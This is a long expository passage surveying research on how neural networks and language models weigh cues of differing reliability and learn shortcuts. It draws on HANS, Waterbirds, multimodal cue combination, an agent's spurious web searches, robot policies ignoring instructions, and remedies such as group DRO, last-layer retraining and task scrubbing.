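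The note had an effect even when it was rare in training. When a nominal 1% to 10% of the CommonsenseQA training questions carried notes, accuracy with a misleading note fell as that share grew, and even the 1% models did worse than separate models trained without notes. These were single runs with test sets of different sizes, so the effect at 1% is uncertain. Telling fully trained models to ignore the note hardly helped. Qwen3 and Gemma still followed it on 97% and 100% of questions, respectively.

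Some of this reliance may predate the fine-tuning. A Qwen3 model trained on general instructions, with no annotated questions, followed the misleading note 59.7% of the time. It behaved like a learner whose prior already favoured the cue. Training on questions without notes may suppress this tendency. If so, comparing against models trained that way overstates the effect of the annotated examples.

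Fine-tuning can also change how much a model later learns from a source. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) describes a model first trained on statements with one tag for a reliable source and another for an unreliable one. In a second round of training, the model learned more from new statements from the reliable source. The experiment suggests that a network can apply something like an estimate of a source's reliability to statements it has not seen before.

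### Weighing cues at the time of answering

So far, a cue's reliability has meant its average over many examples. But reliability can also vary from one example to the next, as when one photograph is sharp and another is blurred. A trained network's weights stay fixed, but its activations depend on the input, so it could still give a blurred photograph less influence on its output than a sharp one.

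Researchers test this by comparing a model with an ideal observer, a calculation that combines the cues as well as their errors allow. Suppose a model has to estimate a position from an image and a sentence, and the errors of the two cues are independent and average out to zero. The ideal weight on the image is then

image weight = (1 / image variance) / (1 / image variance + 1 / text variance)

where variance is the average squared error when the model has only that cue. If the typical error is 0.05 from the image and 0.10 from the text, the image should get a weight of 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8, and the text 0.2.

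Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, applied this approach to nine models that accept both text and images. When they blurred the images in a task about the lengths of lines, many of the models gave the images less weight. But accurate models didn't always weight the cues well. In a task about distances in a maze, GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect with text alone but gave the image too much weight when it had both. Llama-4 Maverick did better than the ideal weighted average, which is possible because a model can combine cues in more complicated ways than averaging them.

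Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, varied the reliability of both a visual cue and a verbal one. Six models had to locate a red marker on a ruled line from 0 to 1. The marker ranged from a sharp dot to a wide, noisy blob, and a sentence gave its position either exactly or as a range. In the conflict trials, the two cues disagreed by 0.05 or 0.10.

All six models gave the image more weight when the ideal observer did, but they adjusted too little. A slope of 1 would mean that a model's weight changed exactly as much as the ideal weight. The slopes ranged from 0.11 for Phi-4-multimodal to 0.82 for Qwen3-VL-32B. These slopes are based on treating every value in the range as equally likely when modeling the sentence. Treating the sentence's error as normally distributed instead gives slopes from 0.23 to 0.99.

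The average weights also don't show what the models did on each trial. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence. A weight of 0.3 on the image could therefore mean that a model copied the text on most trials and read the image on the others, without blending the two. Removing the ruler made the image much harder to read, and five of the six models then gave the image a weight of 0.07 or less, although the ideal weights were between 0.02 and 0.20.

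A tendency to follow text doesn't have to come from giving text too much weight. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated the strength of the evidence from the weight a model gives it. They asked four small models questions for which a passage and an image supported different answers, then blurred the image or replaced words in the passage at random. They measured how far the passage alone and the image alone moved the model's log-odds between the two answers, and fitted this rule:

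combined log-odds = starting log-odds + text weight × text evidence + image weight × image evidence

With both weights at 1, this is the odds rule from the first section, written with logarithms. Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was degraded. The rule then explained 69% to 86% of the variation in the models' preferences when both sources were degraded. A rule that followed the stronger source did clearly worse.

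Qwen3.5-4B gave the text 0.675 times as much weight as the image. On questions about real-world scenes, the text evidence was 2.88 times as strong as the image evidence, so the text contributed nearly twice as much (2.88 × 0.675 = 1.94). On questions about scanned documents, the two contributions were almost equal. The same model can therefore rely more on the text for one set of questions and more on the image for another without changing how it combines them.

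But the "evidence" in this rule comes from the model's own answers. A model that is far too confident in a passage would therefore appear to have strong text evidence and no bias. There was also no correct answer to check the estimates against. The good fit shows that these models combine their own estimates fairly consistently, but the estimates could be wrong.

A network can also ignore a perfectly reliable cue. Xie and Alanwar tested OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. In one set of tasks, every scene allowed ten goals, so only the instruction identified the right one. When the researchers swapped in a different instruction, the robot carried it out 97% of the time. In another set, the arrangement of objects also identified the task during training, and the robot carried out the swapped instruction at most 1% of the time.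 The instruction was always correct during training in both sets, but in the second it added nothing to what the scene already showed.

A second robot model, π0.5, did not ignore the redundant instruction completely. It carried out the swapped instruction in 28% of cases, the original task in 30%, and neither in 42%. Xie and Alanwar then tried to create a shortcut by painting a coloured square in every training image, with a different colour for each task. The fine-tuned OpenVLA model ignored the square and carried out conflicting instructions 92% of the time, about the same as a model trained without squares. They attribute this to the model already being able to use the instructions well enough to fit the data. This is the gradient starvation described in the third section, but here the starved cue was the square, which was the intended shortcut.

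### Recognising the better source and following it

Language models often get evidence from sources that disagree, and a prompt can state how reliable each source has been. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote scenarios in which two sources made conflicting reports. One source had been right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports, and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers then swapped these track records and changed nothing else.

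In separate requests, they asked the model which source had the better record and which report it supported. The swap effect is how many percentage points more often the model chose a report after the swap gave its source the better record. It is 0 if the swap makes no difference on average and 100 if the model always switches to that report.

| Model | Recognises the better record | Swap effect |
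|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

All seven models could nearly always identify the source with the better record, but only some of them followed it. With the ten imaginary observations from earlier, the estimated reliabilities would be 12/18 = 0.67 and 9/18 = 0.50, and using more or fewer imaginary observations wouldn't change their order. If nothing else favoured either source, the best rule would be to always follow the better record, which would give a swap effect of 100. Zhang and colleagues don't define a correct choice in these scenarios, so a lower score isn't necessarily an error, but a score near zero means the record barely affected the answer.

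Some of the models with low scores responded strongly to other features of the reports. GPT-5.4's choices shifted by 70.2 points depending on whether the reports came from independent observations, which is a good reason to change an answer. Qwen3.5-27B, which had a swap effect of 0.7, shifted by 43.7 points when the reports were reordered, though order should not affect the answer. All of the models in the table were right at least 96% of the time when a trusted record settled the question, so these differences would not have shown up in a test with clear answers.

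Models can misuse a cue even when they are told how reliable it is. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a Gemma and a Qwen model answered four-option questions with a hint from a predictor whose accuracy the prompt stated. At 25% accuracy, which is chance, the hint should have had no effect, and at 0% it should have ruled out the hinted option. Both models still moved substantially towards the hinted option in both cases.

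Repetition can also outweigh a source's credibility. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open-weight models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference. Repetition doesn't always have this effect. Zhang and colleagues found that repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choice by only 2.0 points, while replacing a shared origin with an independent one changed it by 58.7.

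Zhang and colleagues also tried to make three Qwen models use the track records. Restating the relevant facts in plain prose, without adding new ones, raised the swap effect from 1.0 to 25.6 points for Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 for Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts in a structured record made little further difference, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to about 65 points for both models. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B stayed below 1 point throughout, although the same rule made it respond more to whether reports had independent origins.

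## Do language models and agents still learn shortcuts?

Jia and Wu planted the reward notes in their training questions, but ordinary language data also contain shortcuts that nobody planted. A well-studied example comes from MultiNLI, where word overlap between two sentences suggests that one follows from the other.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted how often three versions of this cue gave the right answer in the training data. In the broadest version, every word of the second sentence appears in the first. In a narrower one, the second sentence is also an unbroken stretch of the first. In the narrowest, that stretch is a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause.

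They then built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs made from templates, in which the cue is wrong half the time. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctors". The last column of the table gives the results for BERT, one of the best models of the time, after training on MultiNLI.

| Version of the cue | Training pairs where it is right | Training pairs where it is wrong | Reliability | BERT on conflicting test pairs |
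|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words reused | 2,158 | 261 | 89% | 16% |
| Unbroken stretch | 1,274 | 72 | 95% | 4% |
| Grammatical unit | 1,004 | 58 | 95% | 16% |

The training counts in each row include those in the rows below it. Guessing would score 50% on the conflicting pairs. BERT scored at least 95% on the aligned pairs and 84% on MultiNLI's own test. Three older networks did worse than BERT on most of the conflicting pairs, with scores from 1% to 11%.

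BERT probably had the information it needed to tell subject from object, since it does well on tests of whether a verb agrees with its subject, which require finding the subject. Yet it got 0% of the HANS pairs that swap subject and object right. People also found HANS difficult, but they didn't make the same mistake. Online workers were right on 75% of the pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and 77% of those where it doesn't.

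The cue is rare in its strict form, where every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. Only 2,419 of the 392,702 training pairs fit, an availability of 0.6%. BERT may have learned about overlap mostly from pairs that share many but not all of their words, which these counts leave out. Overlap gives the wrong answer in 261 of the 2,419 pairs, but 133 of those have a negation in the first sentence only, so a network could get them right with a second shortcut based on negation. That leaves 128 pairs, about one in 3,000 of the full training set, from which it could learn that overlap isn't enough.

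When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 sentence pairs like those in HANS to the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%. But when they left some types of pair out of the added data, BERT scored 0% on passives where the second sentence follows from the first, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". In all the passives that remained in the added data, the second sentence did not follow, so BERT may have learned to treat the passive itself as a cue for that answer.

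### Later models on the same test

The average score was as uninformative here as in the image experiments. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports that BERT models with similar MultiNLI scores ranged from 5% to 55% on the conflicting word-overlap pairs. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) compared models of different sizes after one and six passes through the training data. RoBERTa has much the same design as BERT but was trained on more text. The figures are medians of six runs.

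| Model | Passes | MultiNLI | Aligned pairs | Conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% |

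Longer training changed the models' behaviour far more than their MultiNLI scores. Similarly, in the logistic regression example, the better cue became dominant only after most of the loss had gone. Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the shortcut by the accuracy gap between aligned and conflicting pairs, which is misleading for BERT-base. Its gap shrank from 93.7 to 18.5 points, but the average of the two accuracies rose only from about 50% to 53%. BERT-base had mostly started answering "doesn't follow" more often and was not much better at telling the pairs apart. RoBERTa-large did get better at telling them apart, with an average of 96%.

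Increasing a model's size helps only beyond a certain point. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) found no benefit in going from BERT-tiny to BERT-medium. A model that avoids the shortcut in one task may still rely on it in another. When Bandel and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large to recognise paraphrases, it was right on only 23.9% of conflicting pairs, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", even after six passes through the training data. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that an ordinarily trained BERT still scores about 10%, 1% and 5% on the three kinds of conflicting pair in HANS.

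### How pretraining changes the choice

BERT and RoBERTa are first pretrained to guess hidden words in large amounts of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights using examples of a task. Pretraining can make grammatical cues easier to extract, including the core cue of a task like HANS. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on sentences that fit a grammatical rule and a superficial one equally well. The models learned to represent the grammatical cues early in pretraining, but relied on them over superficial cues only after pretraining on far more text.

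Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict which cue a model would choose after fine-tuning. They measured how hard each cue is to extract by its description length in bits, which they estimated from how quickly a classifier learned to detect the cue, much as Marty and colleagues later did for their simple images. Their measure is

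relative extractability = bits for the shortcut cue / bits for the core cue

A value above 1 means that the core cue is the easier one.

The second factor was p, the share of training examples that contained the shortcut cue without the core cue. Half of the remaining examples contained both cues and half contained neither. When the shortcut cue was present, its reliability was therefore (1 − p)/(1 + p), which is 98% when p is 1%, 82% when p is 10%, and 33% when p is 50%.

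In an artificial task with sequences of ten numbers, the shortcut cue was the presence of a 2. When the core cue was the presence of a 1, the two cues were about equally easy to extract. A small network then made no errors on examples where the cues conflicted, even if only 0.1% of its training examples (200 out of 200,000) were of this kind. When the core cue was that the first and last numbers matched, extracting it took about a thousand times as many bits as extracting the shortcut, and the network still made errors even when the cues conflicted in a large share of the training examples.

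Lovering and colleagues generated 20 pairs of cues and fine-tuned language models to judge whether sentences were grammatical. In one pair, the core cue was whether the subject agreed with the verb, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. For each pair, they found the smallest p at which the model was almost perfect. The easier the core cue was relative to the shortcut, the smaller this p tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the core cue was clearly easier, models used it even if the two cues always appeared together in training.

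The correlation is partly built into the method. To measure how easily the core cue could be extracted from these sentences, Lovering and colleagues trained a classifier to separate sentences with both cues from sentences with only the shortcut. A fine-tuned model has to make the same distinction to get the conflicting examples right, so a distinction that is slow to learn in one setting is likely to be slow to learn in the other. The measure can still help predict how many conflicting examples a developer needs. The researchers also point out that they haven't shown that extractability causes a model to rely on one cue over the other. Showing that would require making a cue easier to extract before fine-tuning and checking whether the model relied on it more.

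### When training gives a score instead of an answer

In fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, a scoring program rewards the model's own responses, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely without showing the model a correct answer. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated Lovering and colleagues' test with this kind of training. They rewarded GPT-2 for writing a positive continuation of a film review if the core cue was present and a negative one if it wasn't. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of 10. The core cue was a rating above 6, and the shortcut cue was the word "review" before the rating.

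GPT-2 needed no conflicting examples for the easiest core cues. As the core cue got harder to extract, the share of conflicting examples it needed rose to 1% in one task, 5% in the rating task, and 50% in a task that depended on counting spaces. At 5%, the shortcut was still right about 90% of the time, so GPT-2 could give up a fairly reliable shortcut if the core cue was easy enough.

In the space-counting task, with many conflicting examples, the model stopped following the shortcut but also did badly when both cues were present, a failure that was much milder in ordinary fine-tuning. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt, in which case it would look free of the shortcut on conflicting examples without having learned the core cue.

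### An agent that searches the web to do mathematics

A language model that can call other programs, such as a search engine, is often called an agent. An agent can learn shortcuts for choosing tools as well as answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights, to use web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions from Natural Questions and 500 mathematics problems from DeepMath. The agent made eight attempts at each question, and the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

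In each training run, the researchers added one of three cues to all the factual questions and none of the mathematics problems. The cues were a fake source label ("Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]"), the tag "[REFERENCE]", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. Each cue had an availability of 50% and appeared only with questions that search could help answer. The agent didn't need the cue, because the questions themselves made it clear that search could help.

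They then gave the agent mathematics problems from DeepMath and GSM8K, with and without the cue. GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems from the last section, was not in the training set.

| Cue | Searches on DeepMath, with / without cue | Searches on GSM8K, with / without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
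| Reference tag | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |

The source label had the largest effect on GSM8K, where it raised the search rate by 39.2 percentage points. The cues changed the search rate by less than half a point before training, and by less than two points after training without cues. The unnecessary searches often did little harm to the answers, so a developer who checked only the final answers could easily miss the shortcut. With the source label, the agent searched on 40% of the GSM8K problems, but its accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 84.4% without the label.

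The same method failed to create a shortcut for Python. Yang and colleagues added cues that looked like code, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the mathematics problems in training, then added the same cues to factual questions. On Natural Questions, two of the three cues changed the rate of Python calls by less than a percentage point. The third raised the rate by 5.2 points, but that cue had already raised it by 3.4 points before any training.

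They attribute the difference to the agent's competence. Its accuracy on factual questions rose steadily during training, while its accuracy on mathematics barely changed. They conclude that a shortcut forms only for a tool that the agent has learned to use well, and suggest that agents may become more susceptible to shortcuts as they improve.

But the agent could already do mathematics before training. It solved about 90% of the GSM8K problems and 58% of the DeepMath ones, but answered only 25% of the Natural Questions. Training without cues raised its score on Natural Questions to about 55% and left DeepMath at about 56%. So the shortcut formed where training had improved the agent most, rather than where the agent was most capable. The training procedure would lead us to expect this, because it makes an attempt more likely if the attempt scores above the average of its group of eight.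 If calling Python didn't raise the score, training wouldn't strengthen Python calls or tie them to a cue. If this explanation is right, a highly capable agent that has little left to learn about a tool might be less at risk, and the experiment can't rule that out.

When Yang and colleagues put the code-like cues on the factual questions, the agent still learned to search, but the cues raised its search rate on mathematics by at most 3.5 points. They conclude that a cue works much better when its meaning fits the tool. The answer-tag instruction doesn't fit this conclusion well, because it had the largest effect on DeepMath without mentioning searching. They say that such instructions are common in systems that retrieve documents, so they may have appeared alongside retrieval in the model's pretraining data. In Jia and Wu's fine-tuning experiments, by contrast, a nonsense word worked as well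 as a meaningful one.

With the answer-tag instruction, they also varied the cue's reliability, meaning how often a question with the cue was one that called for search.

| Reliability of the cue | Rise in searches, DeepMath | Rise in searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
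| 60% | 1.4 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |

The agent responded to the cue's reliability, but an ideal learner would have ignored the cue at every level, because the question was enough to identify the suitable tool. Each row comes from one training run, so the apparent threshold between 70% and 80% could shift if the training were repeated.

The shortcut nearly disappeared when Yang and colleagues added a penalty for unnecessary tool calls. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, classified each call as necessary or unnecessary, and each unnecessary call reduced the reward by half the amount given for a correct answer. The cues then raised the search rate by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy did not generally fall. To use this method, researchers must specify which decision to check, but they don't have to identify the cue behind the shortcut.

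All these results come from training one 7-billion-parameter model for 30 steps on 1,000 questions, with artificial cues. They show that this kind of training can produce the shortcut, but not how often it does so in the much larger agents that companies deploy.

### Shortcuts from examples in a prompt

A language model can also pick up a rule from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with sixteen labelled examples that fitted two rules equally well. For instance, all the examples labelled 1 were favourable film reviews, and all those labelled 0 were unfavourable restaurant reviews. A favourable restaurant review then showed whether the model was labelling by opinion or by topic.

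The original GPT-3 and a version with further training to follow instructions both relied much more on opinion than on topic, length or punctuation. On MultiNLI and a set of yes/no questions about passages, the original tended to rely on superficial cues such as word overlap, while the instruction-trained version relied on meaning. With toxic comments, neither version clearly relied on one cue over another.

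Gradient starvation can't explain these choices directly, because the model isn't being trained while it reads the prompt. The preferences must come from what the model learned earlier, and they were hard to override. When Si and colleagues wanted the instruction-trained version to use the superficial cue, it did so by default in 30.5% of the cases where the cue and the meaning conflicted. Adding examples that settled which rule was meant raised this to 51.6%, and explaining the label after each example raised it to 64.3%. In these tests, the model's preference for meaning often kept it from following the intended rule. The experiments date from January 2023, and both models are now old.

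### Larger and newer models

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight more recent language models on inference without fine-tuning them. The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. The researchers deleted all the nouns from the sentence pairs, which removes much of the meaning but leaves cues such as negation, and calculated

share kept = (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

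GPT-4o kept 56% of its lead over chance on MultiNLI but only 26% on ANLI, which has fewer such cues because its writers tried to fool strong models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49% on MultiNLI and 25% on ANLI. Grok 4.7 kept 43% and 38%, and was the only model without a large difference between the two. It was also the only one that reasoned before answering, but its results are weak evidence that reasoning helps because they come from 400 pairs per task and a cruder score.

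The models might have memorized MultiNLI during pretraining. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used 368 new pairs, most of them based on Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some pairs imitated MultiNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues. When the nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the pairs in MultiNLI's style than on the others. Removing function words, such as "not", instead of nouns reversed this advantage.

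So these models can still use the shortcut cues in MultiNLI. But this suppression test deletes the nouns, and a careful person who had to guess from the remaining words would use the negation too. To test whether the models rely on such cues over the meaning of an intact sentence, researchers would need complete pairs in which the cue and the meaning conflict, like those in HANS.

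## What makes a network give more weight to the reliable cue?

Researchers have tried two remedies, each of which tests a different explanation for why a network follows the background. One gives conflicting examples more influence on training, which should help if they had too little. The other makes the background harder to use, which should help if the network follows it because it is easier to detect than the reliable cue.

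### Giving the conflicting examples more influence

The most direct remedy is to change how much each example counts in the loss. If the four combinations of bird and background in Waterbirds get equal total weight, each rare picture of a waterbird on land counts about 21 times as much as an average image. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues used when they introduced Waterbirds, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss.

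In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) compared these methods with ordinary training. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. The comparison favours group DRO somewhat, because the researchers tuned its settings for worst-group accuracy but not those for ordinary training. The main drawback of group DRO is that someone has to label the background of every training image.

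On several datasets, networks trained with fixed weights on the training examples got worse as training went on, so the researchers also reported results from versions saved earlier. This fits the third section's point that extra weight does little for examples a network has already memorised.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of an image classifier scores each label by taking a weighted sum of the activations from the layer below. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed replacing this layer after ordinary training and keeping the rest of the network unchanged. The new layer is a logistic regression fit to the activations for held-out images, with equal numbers from each group. The background matches the label in half of these images, so the log-odds of its reliability are zero, and giving it weight would not help the new layer predict the label.

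Replacing the last layer of the ordinarily trained Waterbirds network raised its worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%. The earlier layers had not changed, so they must already have represented the bird well enough to classify it, but the old last layer gave the bird too little weight. Unlike an ordinary probe, the new layer becomes part of the network, so its accuracy is the accuracy of the repaired classifier.

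After the same retraining of its last layer, the group DRO network scored 90%, slightly below the ordinary network. If group DRO had taught it to recognise birds better, it should have kept an advantage. Across six image and text datasets, Izmailov and colleagues found that no special training method kept an advantage of more than 1 to 2 points once they had retrained the last layer.

This counts against the strongest version of gradient starvation, in which the shortcut prevents the network from learning the core cue at all. But the networks had been pretrained, on ImageNet for the image tasks, so they may have been able to recognise birds before they saw Waterbirds. The objection applies less to two of the datasets, which contain satellite photographs and chest X-rays that look little like the images in ImageNet. Pretraining still strongly affected how well the activations represented the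 core cue. A more modern pretrained network, trained in the ordinary way and given a new last layer, reached 97% on Waterbirds.

Retraining one layer takes little computation but requires held-out images with known backgrounds. Fazla and Hashemi's 2026 method for choosing training data reached 91.9% on the same measure without background labels. The two studies trained their networks differently, so the figures don't show which method is better.

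### Training with larger steps

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that raising the learning rate can reduce reliance on a shortcut without anyone having to label the shortcut first.

They attribute this to the network's confidence early in training, when it follows the shortcut on nearly every example. Suppose 95% of examples are aligned. If the network is 75% confident in the shortcut's answer, each aligned example pushes on the weights with a strength of 0.25 and each conflicting one with a strength of 0.75. The conflicting examples then supply 14% of the total push. At 99% confidence, they supply 84%. High learning rates make the network's outputs grow quickly, which raises its confidence, so the conflicting examples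 soon dominate training, much as if they had been counted more heavily in the loss.

But a network trained with a low learning rate also becomes confident eventually, so this can't be the whole explanation. Barsbey and colleagues suggest that low learning rates let the network keep its shortcut and memorise the exceptions, while high learning rates disrupt the parts that rely on the shortcut. Their main evidence is that final accuracy correlates strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from conflicting examples during training. They describe their explanation as incomplete.

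The effect of the learning rate varied a lot across architectures and datasets. In the version of Colored MNIST tested, the digit's shape always indicated the label, and its colour indicated the label in 97.5% of training images. On test images where colour was uninformative, a ResNet-18 scored between 68.3% and 91.5%, depending on the learning rate, while a plain fully connected network ranged only from 72.7% to 76.1%. On CelebA, a vision transformer's worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2% across learning rates.

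Tuning other settings gave nearly the same accuracy as tuning the learning rate. In a separate comparison on Colored MNIST, the best learning rate gave 92.2%, the best setting of a loss that emphasises hard examples gave 91.8%, and the best momentum gave 91.2%. Momentum carries part of each update over into the next one, so raising it also makes the steps larger. A high learning rate can make training fail, and the researchers only tried rates up to the point where training failed or accuracy fell sharply.

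### Making the shortcut harder to use

In Xie and Alanwar's experiments, a robot ignored its instructions when it could identify the task from the scene. Removing the camera would remove such a shortcut, but the robot also needs the camera to find and grasp objects. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) did not change the images but interfered with how the network learned from them.

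In one experiment, robot models were trained on two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, so the angle identified the task as reliably as the instruction did. The angles were then swapped to test whether the robot completed the instructed task or attempted the one paired with that angle in training.

The task scrubbing method adds a small classifier that predicts the task from the visual activations. Training improves this classifier, but it also changes the visual part of the network to make the classifier worse. As a result, the network's representation of the camera angle keeps shifting, while the instruction remains a stable guide to the task. The table gives averages over three training runs, without and with scrubbing.

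| Robot model | Success, swapped angles | Follows the angle, swapped angles | Success, original angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% / 48% | 99% / 0% | 70% / 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% / 28% | 100% / 28% | 66% / 45% |
| MiniVLA | 0% / 26% | 100% / 0% | 50% / 44% |
| SmolVLA | 10% / 73% | 0% / 0% | 62% / 74% |

Scrubbing made the cue harder to learn from during training but did not erase it, since the task could still be decoded from the visual activations with a new probe after training. The cue's availability and reliability were also unchanged, which supports the view that extractability affects which cue a network comes to rely on. Penalising the network for attending to the images worked less well. With this penalty, π0 still followed the camera angle in 68% of the swapped trials.

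For π0.5, success with the original angles fell by 21 points, and one of the three runs kept the shortcut almost completely. SmolVLA never followed the angle, even without scrubbing, but it usually failed the instructed task too, so a shortcut rate of zero isn't enough to show that a robot follows instructions. Gerigk and colleagues also chose the scrubbing strength for each model from trials with swapped cues, which a developer can't run without knowing what the shortcut is.

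### How removing a cue can lower accuracy

Removing a shortcut cue can make a network less accurate even if the core cues determine the answer completely. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show why with a very small example. There are two core cues, z₁ and z₂, and the task is to predict a number:

right answer = 2z₁ + 2z₂

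shortcut cue s = z₁ + αz₂

Here α is a fixed number. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and the right answer is 2. The model is linear. Of the rules that fit the data, it uses the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is the one gradient descent tends to find.

Without the shortcut, the model gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of 0, and the sum of squares is 4. With the shortcut, it can give z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, and the sum is only 2. Its prediction is then

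z₁ + s = z₁ + (z₁ + αz₂) = 2z₁ + αz₂

The model that uses the shortcut acts as if z₂ had a weight of α. The true weight is 2 and the model without the shortcut uses 0, so using the shortcut gives the better rule whenever α is between 0 and 4.

In a new case with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 1, the right answer is 4. The model without the shortcut predicts 2. The model with the shortcut predicts 3.5 if α is 1.5, but only 1 if α is −1, so removing the shortcut helps in the second case. The training example gives no information about z₂, so the shortcut supplies a guess, which may be good or bad.

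With a third core cue, the guess can be good for one cue and bad for another, so removing the shortcut helps some groups and harms others. Removing one of two shortcuts can also increase reliance on the other, as in another of Khani and Liang's examples, where the remaining shortcut's weight rises from 2/3 to 1. Balancing the data doesn't reliably avoid the problem, because they prove that with fewer examples than core cues, removing the shortcut can raise or lower the error even if the shortcut is statistically independent of the answer.

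The researchers found a similar pattern in CelebA photographs. A small network had to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick, using 1,000 labelled photographs and a separate note on whether the person wore earrings. They then removed the note and left the photographs unchanged.

| Person in the photograph | Share | With note | Without note | Self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
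| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Both conflicting groups gained, and both aligned groups lost. The net loss was one point, because the aligned groups are larger. The last column shows the results of a method that recovers most of that loss. The network with the note is used to label 50,000 more photographs, and a new network learns from those labels without seeing the note. The new network learns from the extra photographs how the core cues vary, so it no longer needs the shortcut to make up for missing information. In another of the paper's datasets, the difference between using and removing the shortcut also shrank as the number of labelled examples grew.

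### Ignoring a cue and knowing when to trust it

The best rule for cues A and B in the first section still uses A, but follows B when the two conflict. Most remedies produce a cruder rule, because they involve training on data where the shortcut is useless and testing on cases where it is wrong.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested for the difference in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. Consistency training teaches a language model to answer a question the same way with and without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". They applied four versions of it to two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each version matches a different thing with and without the hint: the model's written answers, its activations, its attention patterns, or how often it gives the hinted answer.

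They then took questions that a model got wrong without a hint and added a hint to either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, Gemma followed 62% of the right hints and 57% of the wrong ones. After training with the version that matches written answers, it followed 6% and 5%. Right hints also lost about as much influence as wrong ones with the other versions and with the Llama model.

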